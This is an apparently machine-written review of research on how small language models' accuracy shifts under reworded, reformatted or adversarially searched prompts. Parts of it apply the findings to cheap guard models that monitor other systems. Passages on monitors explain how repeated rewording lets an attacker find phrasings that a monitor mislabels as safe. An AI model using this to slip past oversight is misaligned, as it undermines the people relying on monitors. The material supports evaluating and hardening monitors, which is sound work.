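# Brittleness of small language models under reworded and adversarial prompts

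## What few-shot competence means and how rewording tests it

A language model predicts the next piece of text from the text before it. Developers can use one as a classifier by describing the task in the prompt and reading the label the model produces. Small language models, those with up to about 10 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), often do this well once the prompt contains a few solved examples. A model is brittle if it tends to lose that performance when someone rewords, reformats or deliberately alters the prompt without changing the correct answer.

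*Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025), which tests small models, uses a prompt that asks whether a film review is positive or negative and first gives two labeled examples: "Amazing film!" with the label POS and "Waste of time." with the label NEG. Suppose an 8-billion-parameter model reads this prompt, followed by the review "I expected to hate it and stayed for the credits", and answers POS. Someone then changes the instruction from "classify the sentiment of the following review" to "label the sentiment of this review", and the model answers NEG, although the review, the examples and the parameters haven't changed. It is then unclear whether the model can classify this review.

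That case is invented, but similar ones have been documented. *What Did I Do Wrong?* (Errica, Siracusano and colleagues, 2024) shows that GPT-3.5, which is not a small model, put a question in a different class after a grammatical article was added to one class's definition. In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues asked Falcon-7B to write a word that does not "contain" a given letter. It succeeded 81% of the time, but only 19% of the time when "have" replaced "contain".

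An isolated flip is fairly easy to explain. The model computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word) from all the tokens in the prompt, and it has no built-in rule for ignoring the choice between "classify" and "label". If POS had a probability of 52% and NEG 48%, moving three points from POS to NEG would change the answer. It is less clear whether near-ties can explain a drop as large as Falcon-7B's.

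### From a handful of examples to a score

A few-shot prompt contains a handful of solved examples before the case the model has to answer, while a zero-shot prompt contains none. The examples don't change the model's parameters, so whatever the model picks up from them doesn't carry over to the next prompt.

A benchmark is a fixed list of items with correct answers (the gold answers) written in advance. A scoring program puts every item into the same template and reports the model's accuracy, which is the share of its answers that match the gold answers. A score of 80% shows only that the model labelled 80% of these items correctly with this template and these examples. Calling the model competent at the task also implies that it would do about as well under any prompt that states the task clearly. Rewording the prompt without changing the task tests whether this is true.

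The additional claim matters a good deal for monitors, which are models that read another system's inputs or outputs and raise flags. One kind is the guard model, which developers train to label prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. A monitor has to read every message, including the harmless ones that make up the great majority, so it adds computation to every request. In an ordinary dense model, the computation per token grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, so an 8-billion-parameter monitor needs about a ninth of the computation of a 70-billion-parameter one on the same text. The smaller monitor also answers sooner, and a developer can run it on modest hardware without sending users' messages to another company. Few-shot prompting also saves the expense of training.

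The developer mainly wants high recall from this cheap monitor, meaning that it flags a large share of the harmful cases. If recall depends on how a harmful request is phrased, recall measured on one set of phrasings is a poor guide to recall on another.

### Kinds of change

A meaning-preserving change is any change to a prompt that leaves the correct answer the same. The table shows four kinds applied to a prompt that screens messages. A paraphrase says the same thing in other words, and it matters whether it rewords the instruction or the item.

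| Kind of change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt format: separators, spacing, capitals, option labels | Answer: safe / unsafe | ANSWER - (a) safe (b) unsafe |
| Typing noise | How do I reset my password? | How do I reste my pasword? |
| Paraphrase of the instruction | Classify the following text as safe or unsafe. | Label this text as safe or unsafe. |
| Paraphrase of the item | How do I reset my password? | What are the steps for resetting my password? |

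Researchers mostly generate these changes automatically. In *POSIX*, Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2024) made 60 variants of each prompt for models of 1 to 13 billion parameters: 20 with spelling errors, 20 with a different template and 20 paraphrased by GPT-3.5-Turbo. To create the spelling errors, their program picked one, two, four or eight tokens and inserted a letter, deleted a letter, swapped two neighbouring letters or replaced a letter with one from an adjacent key. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1-mini rewrite benchmark questions following an instruction, such as to reorder the clauses or adopt a casual tone.

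The categories can overlap. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) compares three openings of a classification instruction, much like those in the table. It also varies how strictly the prompt demands a bare label, from free explanation to a forced choice between two options. Varying the strictness changes both the wording and what counts as an acceptable answer.

The instruction and the item also differ in who controls their wording. The operator of a monitor writes the instruction once and can test several versions first. Mizrahi and colleagues therefore propose that developers building a specific application look at a model's best-performing instruction and confirm it on fresh data. The operator can't choose the item's wording because the user writes it, and the user may be careless, writing in a second language or trying to get past the monitor.

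### Samples, worst cases, attacks and new prompts

There are at least four tests of whether a model is "robust to rewording", and a model can do well on one and badly on another. People often use the phrase without saying which test the model passed.

Randomly sampling rewordings estimates a model's average performance across the wordings that some process produces. For example, Errica and colleagues had language models rephrase each task description until they had 30 versions, and found that adding more did not change the results significantly. Such an estimate applies only to the process that produced the rewordings. Real users write messier and more varied text than a careful paraphrasing model does, so Faghih and colleagues treat their figures as conservative lower bounds on instability.

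A researcher can also draw up a fixed set of rewordings and look at the worst result. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) applies 26 linguistic changes to each of its prompts, one of which asks for the emotion in a post and includes a few solved examples. The average score over the 26 versions and the lowest score measure different things. The lowest shows that a bad wording exists, but not how often anyone would use it, and it can only get worse as the set grows. The Falcon-7B result above is also an extreme case chosen from a larger set. Mizrahi and colleagues had an average of 240 valid instructions per task in that benchmark, and they picked the pair to show how much a tiny edit can matter.

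An adversarial change is an alteration to a prompt found by deliberate search, in which a person or program alters the prompt, reads the model's answer, keeps the alterations that bring it closer to failure, and tries again. Because the search adapts to the model's answers, unlike a fixed set of rewordings written in advance, its result depends on the number of attempts and on how much of the model's output the attacker can see. A successful attack proves that someone with those means can make the model fail, but an unsuccessful one proves much less, because a better attacker might succeed.

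Suppose a monitor labels a harmful message "safe" under one wording in 50. A single random rewording has a 2% chance of exposing the problem. With 30 independent rewordings, the chance that at least one exposes it is 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 45%, and with 200 it is 98%. An attacker who can keep trying will almost certainly find such a wording, and sooner if the monitor's answers give hints. The same monitor's failure rate on this message therefore depends on how many rewordings the test tries and how it chooses them.

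Testing a model on new prompts is different from testing it on reworded ones. When a guard model is tested on a topic missing from its training data, each prompt has its own correct answer and there is no original prompt to compare it with. If accuracy is 90% on the old prompts and 70% on the new ones, the model may have failed to generalise, or the new prompts may be harder for any model. Such a test helps show how far the model's competence extends, but it cannot establish whether its verdict on a given message is stable under rewording. A model with perfectly stable verdicts could still fail the test.

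### Measures, and a worked example

Four measures recur in this literature, sometimes under other names.

- The drop is the accuracy on the original prompts minus the accuracy on the altered ones, in percentage points.
- The spread is the difference between the best and the worst accuracy over a set of equivalent prompts. Chatterjee and colleagues credit it to Sclar and colleagues (2023), who used it for prompt templates.
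- Worst-case accuracy is the share of items that the model answers correctly under every wording tested.
- The label flip rate is the share of items for which at least one paraphrase reverses the classifier's verdict.

On 100 items with two possible labels, a model could get 80 right with both the original wording and a paraphrase, even though ten answers changed from right to wrong and ten from wrong to right.

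| | Right after | Wrong after |
|---|---|---|
| Right before | 70 | 10 |
| Wrong before | 10 | 10 |

Accuracy is 80% under both wordings, so the drop and the spread are both 0. But the model changed its verdict on 20 of the 100 items, a label flip rate of 20%. Worst-case accuracy is 70%, because it counts an item as correct only if the model is right under both wordings. It can therefore be lower than the accuracy under the least favourable prompt.

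The two scores of 80 alone would not have shown any of this. They are consistent with no flips, if the model gets the same 80 items right both times, and with as many as 40, if it gets only 60 right both times and every error under one wording falls on an item it gets right under the other. With five wordings, the model could score 80% on each and still get no item right under all five, because the errors could fall on five separate groups of 20 items. A stable average therefore shows that losses and gains balance, but results on individual items may still change.

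Faghih and colleagues found a similar pattern when they tested the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen-3 on 511 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions. The model got 16.9% right in the original wording and also 16.9% when they took the most common result across all wordings of each question. But for 23.12% of the questions, these two results differed. Unlike the table above, the grading had three categories, so some of these changes will have been between a wrong answer and no answer. They used deterministic decoding, in which the model does not pick its words at random, because otherwise some answers would change even if the prompt did not.

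When a task has more than two labels, accuracy also misses changes from one wrong label to another. Chatterjee and colleagues give this as a reason not to use accuracy as a stand-in for sensitivity, since a model that repeats the same mistake across wordings behaves differently from one that makes a new mistake for each wording.

Any flip rate should be reported with the number of paraphrases used. *Global Automation Atlas* (2026) used gemini-3.1-flash-lite, whose size is not public, to label work tasks as exposed or not exposed to automation, and then relabelled 1,000 of them under three rewordings of the instruction. The new labels matched the old for 88.7%, 87.0% and 84.3% of the tasks, so each rewording changed between 11.3% and 15.7% of the labels. The share of tasks whose label changed under at least one of the three rewordings is between 15.7%, if the changes overlapped as much as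 possible, and 40.0%, if they never overlapped.

Flip rates need no gold answers, which is convenient for a monitor that reads unlabelled traffic. They are coarse, though. An item with 29 verdicts of "unsafe" and one of "safe" counts the same as an item that splits 15 to 15. Errica and colleagues offer a finer measure, also without gold answers, which they call sensitivity. For one item with C possible labels it is

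S = −Σ p(y) ln p(y) / ln C,

where p(y) is the average probability of label y across the rewordings. If the model gives one firm label per wording, p(y) is just the share of wordings that produce y. Sensitivity is then 0 when all the verdicts agree and 1 when they divide evenly among the labels, and a 27-to-3 split between two labels comes to about 0.47.

### Checking that the meaning survived

All of these comparisons assume that the altered prompt still has the same correct answer. Suppose someone paraphrases "How do people pick locks?" as "How do I pick my neighbour's lock?". A monitor that flags only the second is responding to a real difference, but a test with unchecked paraphrases would record a flip and count it as brittleness. Smaller edits can also change the correct answer. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), which had experts check a sample of its changes,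 gives the example of splitting the words in "greater than".

Automatic paraphrases go wrong fairly often. Annotators who checked Mizrahi and colleagues' reworded instructions accepted 90% for one benchmark and about 84% for another. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) had two other models judge each rewrite separately for equivalence, preserved constraints, natural English and a real change of wording, and kept 262 of 285 prompts.

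To filter paraphrases, Faghih and colleagues discarded those that shared too many words with the original question, asked GPT-4.1-mini whether the two questions were interchangeable, and used an entailment model to estimate whether each followed from the other. Human annotators then judged about 1,250 pairs and agreed with the filters in 92% to 98% of cases, depending on the benchmark. Agreement was lowest on the arithmetic problems of GSM8K, and with about eight paraphrases per problem, some bad ones may have affected the results. Requiring a second model, GPT-5, to approve every paraphrase raised agreement on GSM8K to about 98%. The share of problems on which the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen-3's result on the original wording differed from its most common result fell only from 11.4% to 10.8%, so bad paraphrases are unlikely to explain most of that instability.

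Mizrahi and colleagues conclude that their method doesn't need manual checking. That may be fair for average accuracy, but it is harder to accept for worst-case accuracy. Suppose a perfect model is tested on ten paraphrases of each item, and each paraphrase has an independent one-in-ten chance of changing the correct answer. The model's average accuracy is 90% when scored against the original answers. The chance that all ten paraphrases of an item keep the original answer is 0.9¹⁰, so the model's worst-case accuracy is about 35%.

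## What examples in a prompt teach a small model

The film-review prompt with "Amazing film!" labelled POS and "Waste of time." labelled NEG limits the answer to two labels, so that the model doesn't reply "four stars" or write a paragraph. It shows that a label follows each review and that the reviews will be short comments on films. It may also convey the rule that praise gets POS and complaints get NEG.

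Training on a large part of the web exposes a model to many film reviews, so it can probably already tell praise from complaint. Once it has the labels, the layout and the kind of text, it could score well without learning from the examples how to match reviews to labels. If the labels were A and B, though, it would need the examples to show which letter stands for praise.

Reversing the labels in the examples distinguishes between the two possibilities. Suppose the prompt labels praise as NEG and complaints as POS, while the scoring program still uses the true labels. A model that takes the rule from the examples will get nearly everything wrong, while one that relies on its training will answer much as before.

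### Examples with the wrong labels

*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) tested six language models on prompts whose examples had wrong or random labels. Four of the models were small (774 million to 6.7 billion parameters), and the other two had 13 billion and 175 billion. Each model used two methods of choosing an answer, making 12 set-ups. The "direct" method picks the label that is most probable after the text, and the "channel" method picks the label that makes the text most probable. The prompts usually contained 16 examples, and the 26 datasets covered sentiment, hate speech, question answering and other tasks with a fixed choice of answers.

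Random labels lowered scores by 0 to 5 points in nearly all the set-ups, with an average drop of 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. The classification scores are F1 averages that weight all labels equally. On nine of the datasets, the researchers also tested prompts in which every example had a wrong label. The 774-million-parameter MetaICL, which had extra training on few-shot prompts, kept 92% of the benefit of the examples in classification and all of it in multiple choice. The 6-billion-parameter GPT-J kept 97% in multiple choice. Its classification score fell by nearly 10 points but was still higher than with no examples.

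Min and colleagues changed one part of the examples at a time to find out where the benefit came from. Replacing the example texts with random sentences lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in three of the four set-ups they compared. Using random English words as labels lowered scores by 5 to 16 points with the direct method but by at most 2 with the channel method, where the model doesn't have to produce a label. When the prompt listed only the texts or only the labels, the models did about as badly as with no examples, or worse. MetaICL, using the direct method, kept 95% of the benefit in classification when the examples paired random sentences with random labels.

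Examples may still teach a rule in some cases. Random labels lowered GPT-J's score by nearly 14 points on one dataset of financial news, a drop that does not show in the averages. Some of the direct set-ups scored close to random guessing on many classification datasets even with correct labels, so random labels could not lower their scores much. Min and colleagues also cite later work by Kim and colleagues, who found that reversed labels substantially lower classification performance. The experiments by Min and colleagues do show that these models, all from 2019 to 2021, could get much of the benefit of examples without correct pairings of inputs and labels.

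Min and colleagues suggest that few-shot prompting may not work for a rule that the model didn't pick up in training, which is a worry for anyone building a monitor. For example, a company might want to flag messages in which its staff promise a delivery date. Hate speech is a familiar category, so good few-shot results on it would be weak evidence that the same model can apply the company's rule.

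### The order of the examples

The order of the examples in a prompt can greatly change a small model's accuracy, which suggests that examples do more than remind the model of a task it could already do. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) gave the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 ten different sets of four labelled film-review sentences and tried each set in all 24 possible orders. Changing the order alone could move accuracy from 54.3%, close to chance, to 93.4%. In another prompt, with one negative and one positive example, swapping the two lowered accuracy from 88.5% to 51.3%.

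They attribute much of this to three biases. The model favours answers that appear often in the prompt, answers near its end, and words that were common in the training text. In a test of factual recall, 50.2% of the same model's answers repeated one of the four example answers, when only 24.7% should have. The last example can also outweigh the majority. When the prompt gave three positive reviews followed by one negative, the model labelled nearly 90% of the test reviews negative.

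These biases often push the probabilities for all items in the same direction. With one prompt, the model gave most reviews, including many negative ones, a probability above 50% of being positive. Raising the threshold to 68% brought accuracy to 94%, so the model could still tell the two kinds of review apart. This helps explain how a trivial change to a prompt can cause a very large drop in accuracy, since a shift can move most of one class across the threshold at once, while near-ties flip scattered answers.

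Zhao and colleagues correct for the shift by asking the model to classify an input with no content, such as "N/A". In their example, the model rated "N/A" 61.8% positive and 38.2% negative. They then divide each label's probability for a real review by its probability for the empty input and pick the label with the larger result. A review rated 58% positive and 42% negative gets 0.58 / 0.618 ≈ 0.94 for positive and 0.42 / 0.382 ≈ 1.10 for negative, so the answer changes to negative. With two labels, this raises the threshold for "positive" from 50% to 61.8%. On the film reviews, with four examples, the correction raised the 2.7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy from 59.1% to 79.9%.

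The correction doesn't remove the effect of order. Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, tested GPT-2 and GPT-3 models from 0.1 billion to 175 billion parameters, again with the 24 orders of four examples. Most of the bad orders produced lopsided predictions, which fits the bias explanation. Applying the correction to the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 raised accuracy, but large differences between orders remained. Label bias therefore causes some of the order effects in these models, but probably not all of them.

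Adding examples raised accuracy but didn't reliably reduce the variation. Larger models varied less on some tasks. On film reviews, the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 averaged 78.0% with a standard deviation of 10.7 points, and the 175-billion-parameter version averaged 93.9% with a standard deviation of 0.6. However, Lu and colleagues tried fewer prompts on the larger model because of the cost. In classifying sentences as subjective or objective, the larger model still had a standard deviation of 7.3 points.

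An operator could test several orders and keep the best, but that order may not work as well with a different model. One order scored 88.7% with the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 and 51.6% with the 0.8-billion-parameter version. Across all 24 orders, the rankings for the two GPT-3 models had a correlation of only 0.05. *Order Matters* (2025) compared the effect of choosing different examples with the effect of reordering them, and also reports that orders that work well everywhere are hard to find.

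### FormatSpread: changing only the layout

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, kept the examples and their order fixed and varied only the prompt format. Their program, FormatSpread, treats a format as a series of fields, each with a name such as "Passage", a separator such as a colon, and a slot for the text. It changes the separators, the spacing between fields, the capitalization of the names, and the numbering of options (digits, letters or Roman numerals). It never replaces a name with a synonym, and a few rules exclude unnatural combinations. The researchers chose values that people typically use, but concede that some, such as a double colon, are unusual.

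They took 53 tasks with fixed answer options from a public collection and sampled ten formats for each. They mostly scored answers by ranking, which counts an item as correct if the model gives the right option a higher probability than the other valid options. They repeated the tests with a stricter method, which checks whether the model's text begins with the expected answer.

With ranking, the median spread was 7.5 points across models and numbers of examples. For a fifth of the tasks, the spread was at least 15 points in every setting tested with Llama 2, Meta's family of openly available models. Several tasks had spreads above 70 points, and the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 reached a spread of 76. With the stricter method, the median spread ranged from 12 to 28 points depending on the model.

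The researchers also looked at single changes to a format, mainly in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. The examples below come from four tasks.

| Change | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the colons after "passage" and "answer" | 4.3% | 82.6% |
| Add a space after each double colon | 7.6% | 63.8% |
| Number two sentences [A] and [B] instead of [I] and [II] | 36.0% | 61.4% |
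| Write "comment" and "answer" in lower case instead of capitals | 61.4% | 71.4% |

The task with the missing colons has four possible labels, so random guessing would get about 25% right. A score of 4.3% suggests that the colons pushed the model towards a label that was rarely correct, much as the order of examples can, though Sclar and colleagues didn't test that explanation. The stricter scoring reversed the result for this pair of formats, giving 61.2% with the colons and 33.2% without them, so some of the spread may come from the scoring method.

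These are extreme cases chosen for illustration. With ranking, about 11% of single changes moved accuracy by 5 points or more. When the researchers ran 500 formats through the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, the standard deviation of accuracy on a typical task was about 4 points. An operator who picks a reasonable format at random will usually get fairly close to average accuracy, but will get far lower accuracy on some tasks.

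The spread persisted despite the usual remedies: giving five examples in the prompt instead of one, using a model with 13 or 70 billion parameters instead of 7 billion, and instruction-tuning Falcon-7B (training it further on following written instructions). For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, the researchers widened the search to 320 formats per task. Testing each format on 1,000 items would take 320,000 answers per task, so they limited the search to 40,000. They used half to find the best format and half to find the worst, with a program that repeatedly tested the formats whose results so far looked most extreme.

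With one example in the prompt, the 70-billion-parameter model had a median spread of 17.1 points and a maximum of 87.6. The difference between this median and the earlier 7.5 doesn't show that larger models are more brittle, because the 17.1 came from a wider search, which finds higher and lower scores. Under the stricter scoring, GPT-3.5 had a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56.2.

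As with example order, a good format for one model was often a poor one for another. A format that beat another on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 also beat it on the 13-billion-parameter version only 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This makes comparisons between models unreliable. When either the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 or Falcon-7B led the other by at least 2 points in one format, the trailing model led by at least 2 points in a second format about 14% of the time.

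Improving a prompt's format one change at a time doesn't work well. Sclar and colleagues made two changes in a row and checked whether accuracy moved in the same direction both times. It did in about a third of cases, the same as if the three scores were in random order. An operator therefore has to test a range of formats on labelled data, and repeat the tests after replacing the model.

### Fine-tuning as an alternative

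Fine-tuning uses labelled examples to change the model's parameters, so the examples don't have to appear in every prompt. Raja and Vats (2025), in *Evaluating Generalization and Representation Stability in Small LMs*, compared fine-tuning with few-shot prompting on three versions of GPT-2, with roughly 80 to 350 million parameters. They drew 1,000 film reviews from the IMDb dataset and held back 200 for testing. Accuracy, from the smallest model to the largest, was 48.5%, 49.5% and 53.5% with prompting, and 82.0%, 85.5% and 87.0% with fine-tuning.

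They then tried three prompts for the task. The standard prompt asked for the sentiment of a review, the second phrased the same request as a question, and the third used the labels "good" and "bad" instead of "positive" and "negative". Few-shot accuracy was similar for the first two and fell sharply for the third, especially in the largest model. The fine-tuned models, which had seen only the standard prompt in training, did well on all three.

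This is weaker evidence for the robustness of fine-tuning than it looks. With 200 test reviews, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so none of the few-shot results is clearly different from guessing. A model that can't do the task is poorly suited to testing brittleness. The third prompt also seems to have been much harder for the few-shot models, which had to produce different label words. The fine-tuned models chose between two fixed classes, so for them the only change was a slightly different cue after the review.

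The size of the advantage is doubtful too. Raja and Vats describe both methods as using the same five labelled examples, and 82% to 87% would be remarkably high for fine-tuning on five reviews. Their result fits the idea that training on a task makes a small model less dependent on the prompt. A better test would start with a model that does well under few-shot prompting and change the prompt in the same way for both methods.

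### What happens inside the model

A model may answer a reworded question wrongly because it failed to recover the relevant knowledge, or because it recovered the knowledge but still produced the wrong output. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, looked for the first kind of failure in ten models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They recorded each model's internal activity as it read true and false statements, then trained a small classifier, called a probe, to distinguish the true statements from the false ones. They repeated this after adding typos, reversing the clauses, negating the statements or translating them into French and Spanish.

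They measured how unfamiliar a statement was by its perplexity,

PPL = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln P(uᵢ | u₁, …, uᵢ₋₁)),

where N is the number of tokens and P is the probability that the model gives each token after reading the ones before it. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. For one family of models with public training data, they confirmed that statements with high perplexity contained word sequences that were rarer in that data.

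On simple statements in their original form, a probe for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 would rank a random true statement above a random false one at least 96% of the time. In all the model families, performance fell as the statements became less familiar. Larger Llama models were no more robust and may have been less so. The decline also appeared on questions that the model had answered correctly in a benchmark. Haller and colleagues trained new probes on the altered statements, so the decline can't simply reflect probes that had adapted to the original wording.

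They also asked the models directly whether each statement was true, using a prompt with six solved examples. The answers from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 deteriorated faster than the probes did, with a standardised slope of −0.64, compared with −0.43 and −0.46 for two kinds of probe. Some of the loss may therefore occur after the model has represented the statement, while it is producing an answer.

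Haller and colleagues show that true and false statements become harder to tell apart from a model's activity when the statements look unfamiliar. They suggest that this may explain brittle benchmark scores, but that hasn't yet been confirmed. A probe can detect information that the model doesn't use, and they didn't alter the activity to see whether the answers improved. Translation is also a much larger change than replacing "classify" with "label".

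*Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) examines how models represent the task rather than facts. It uses function vectors, which researchers extract from the activity of particular attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information from one token to another. Adding a function vector to a model's activity can make the model perform a task, such as giving antonyms, without any examples in the prompt. This is stronger causal evidence than a probe provides, because the researcher alters the model's activity and observes a change in behaviour.

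The study extracts one vector from prompts with examples and another from prompts with written instructions. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the two vectors come from partly different sets of attention heads, and using both works better than using either alone. If examples and instructions work through partly separate mechanisms, a small model might handle new examples well but fail on a reworded instruction, or the reverse. That prediction seems reasonable, but the study compares kinds of prompt and doesn't test whether answers stay stable when the wording changes.

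## Paraphrased questions and instructions: the average and the worst case

Small models usually lose some accuracy on paraphrased questions. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (Navarro Carranza, 2025) reports this drop on school science questions from the ARC benchmark. Two instruction-tuned models, Mistral-7B and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, answered 300 questions from the easy set and 299 from the harder set, with no solved examples. Each model answered every question once in its original wording and once as paraphrased by the other model, with the same answer options.

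| Model | Question set | Original | Paraphrased | Drop (from unrounded scores) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Easy | 90% | 84% | 6 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Harder | 89% | 83% | 7 points |
| Mistral-7B | Easy | 84% | 74% | 10 points |
| Mistral-7B | Harder | 75% | 69% | 6 points |

Some wrong answers became right, though more changed the other way. Navarro Carranza doesn't report how many changed in each direction. A drop of 6 percentage points on 300 questions is a net loss of 18 correct answers, which could mean 30 lost and 12 gained. In that case, the standard error of the drop would be about 2 percentage points, so chance alone would be unlikely to explain it.

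The checks on the paraphrases were weak because they didn't test whether the meaning had stayed the same. A program rejected a paraphrase if it was empty, identical to the original or less than 60% as long, and kept the original question if the retries also failed. Navarro Carranza read some of the paraphrases and found that a few had added or left out information. If one paraphrase in 20 left out a detail needed to answer the question, a model with 90% accuracy could lose up to 4.5 percentage points for that reason alone.

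Navarro Carranza also suggests that the models may have memorised some benchmark questions in training. In that case the original score was too high, and the paraphrased score is closer to what the model can do. Most of the messages a monitor reads are new, so rewording them would not lower its accuracy by removing memorised wording.

A much larger test had similar results. Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, used GPT-4o mini to write five paraphrases of each of about 53,000 multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks and gave them to 34 models, again without examples. On MMLU, which has exam questions in 57 subjects, 28 models did worse on the paraphrases, five did about the same and one did better. Across the six benchmarks, the models' answers varied with the wording on 15% to 30% of the questions on average.

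Six of the most consistent models, all with 12 billion parameters or fewer, had almost identical scores on every benchmark, close to the 25% expected from guessing. They probably picked the same option number every time. A label flip rate would make such a model look perfectly robust, so the flip rate should always appear next to accuracy.

### Changing the vocabulary or the grammar

Most paraphrases change both vocabulary and grammar. In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) tested the two changes separately, in zero-shot tests of 23 models with 270 million to 235 billion parameters. To change the vocabulary, they instructed the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 to replace words with synonyms but keep the meaning and any technical terms. To change the grammar, they used a parser to identify the subject, object and other parts of each main clause, then applied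 rules to determine which transformations the sentence allowed, such as turning an active verb into a passive one. The program picked one at random, and Llama rewrote the sentence.

Synonyms lowered scores more than changes in grammar did. On MMLU, accuracy fell by an average of 7.72 points with synonyms and 1.64 with changes in grammar. The difference was smaller on SQuAD, where a model has to find the answer in a passage. The score for word overlap with the correct answer fell by 3.38 points with synonyms and 2.72 with changes in grammar. On AMEGA, a set of clinical questions scored out of 50, scores fell by 1.25 and 0.54 points respectively.

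Kostić and colleagues conclude that models depend more on familiar words than on grammatical structure. Their example suggests another reason for the large drop on MMLU. The question asks which approach expresses Abraham Maslow's idea that some motives matter more for survival than others. The lexical version also reworded the answer options, changing "Hierarchy of needs" to "Ladder of necessities" and "Expectancy-value" to "Anticipation-benefit". These options name psychological theories, and a synonym may no longer identify the theory. On SQuAD, where Llama had to leave the answer's wording in the passage intact, lexical and syntactic changes had similar effects. Part of the 7.72 points may therefore come from damaged questions.

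Model rankings changed less than scores did. Kostić and colleagues compared rankings using Kendall's τ, which is the share of model pairs that stay in the same order minus the share that swap. It was at least 0.98 on MMLU for both kinds of change, and between 0.87 and 0.93 on the other two benchmarks. With 23 models, a τ of 0.87 means that about 16 of the 253 pairs swapped. Under lexical changes, GPT-4.1-Nano fell from eighth to twelfth on SQuAD, but it had scored almost the same as several other models. Lunardi and colleagues also found τ values above 0.9 on all six of their benchmarks. Paraphrasing can thus reorder models with close scores, but it rarely moves a poor model above a good one.

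Kostić and colleagues found that the relation between model size and stability changed direction with the task. Larger models had larger score drops from lexical changes on MMLU (a correlation of 0.84 between the drop and the logarithm of size), but smaller drops on SQuAD (−0.47) and AMEGA (−0.67).

The MMLU result partly reflects how far above chance each model scored on the original questions. The 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 scored 25.7%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, and dropped by only 0.9 points. Dividing each model's drop by its margin over 25% gives a fairer comparison.

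| Model | Original accuracy | Lexical drop | Share of the margin over guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 62.8% | 8.1 points | 21% |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 80.4% | 9.3 points | 17% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 66.0% | 9.7 points | 24% |
| Qwen3, 235 billion | 85.5% | 9.4 points | 16% |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 57.2% | 5.7 points | 18% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 76.5% | 9.5 points | 18% |

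On this measure, the smaller Llama and Qwen models lose more than their larger counterparts, and the two Gemma models lose about the same amount. These results don't support the idea that small models are more robust, though the relation between size and robustness is still inconsistent.

### Rewording the instruction in a few-shot prompt

The tests so far reworded the question and gave the models no solved examples. An operator who writes a few-shot prompt for a monitor also needs to know what happens when the instruction changes. The 26 linguistic changes in the thesis *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* come from an earlier study that it reprints, *Paraphrase Types Elicit Prompt Engineering Capabilities* (Wahle, Ruas and colleagues, 2024). That study reworded the instructions for 120 tasks from 24 families, such as summarization and sentiment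 analysis, in prompts with three to six examples. It tested five models, including the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and the 7-billion-parameter Gemma.

The median effects were small, a gain of 1.16% and a loss of 0.87%, but the same change could help one model and harm another. Changing the forms of words, such as swapping one modal verb for another, improved the performance of the 104-billion-parameter Command R+ by 23.6% on summarization but reduced that of Llama 3 8B by 16.4% and Gemma 7B by 16.1%.

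These three numbers do not establish a rule about model size. Wahle and colleagues sorted the changes into six groups, which gives 720 combinations across five models and 24 task families, and some of those will be extreme. Command R+ was the largest of the five models and also the most sensitive to wording overall, while the two Llama models were the least sensitive.

Some of the rewordings also changed more than the wording. Wahle and colleagues report that "Determine how people feel about this text" worked less well than an instruction to determine whether the sentiment is positive, negative or neutral. The second version lists the possible answers, so it should help. One of their examples of a helpful change in word forms contains the ungrammatical phrase "one should must detect". They acknowledge that the model that wrote the paraphrases sometimes made the wrong type of change.

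Neither an instruction's length nor its similarity to text in a large web collection explained the gains, and no type of change helped consistently across tasks. An operator therefore can't replace testing with a rule such as "use common words".

### The worst wording of each request

Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, measured how badly a model can do on the worst wording of a request. They took 100 varied user requests, had GPT-4 write ten paraphrases of each, and checked and corrected these by hand. GPT-4 Turbo then compared each tested model's response with its own and estimated the probability that the tested model's was better. A score of 50% means the two are equally good.

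For each request, Cao and colleagues took the lowest and highest scores over the eleven wordings, then averaged each over all requests. The table gives their results for the four small models and the largest one.

| Model | Original wording | Average | Worst | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1, 2 billion | 16.3% | 15.3% | 4.4% | 36.6% |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 24.6% | 21.8% | 4.2% | 45.3% |
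| Llama 2, 7 billion | 25.6% | 19.5% | 5.4% | 43.5% |
| Gemma 1.1, 7 billion | 29.6% | 31.0% | 8.7% | 62.4% |
| Llama 2, 70 billion | 32.2% | 29.2% | 9.4% | 54.9% |

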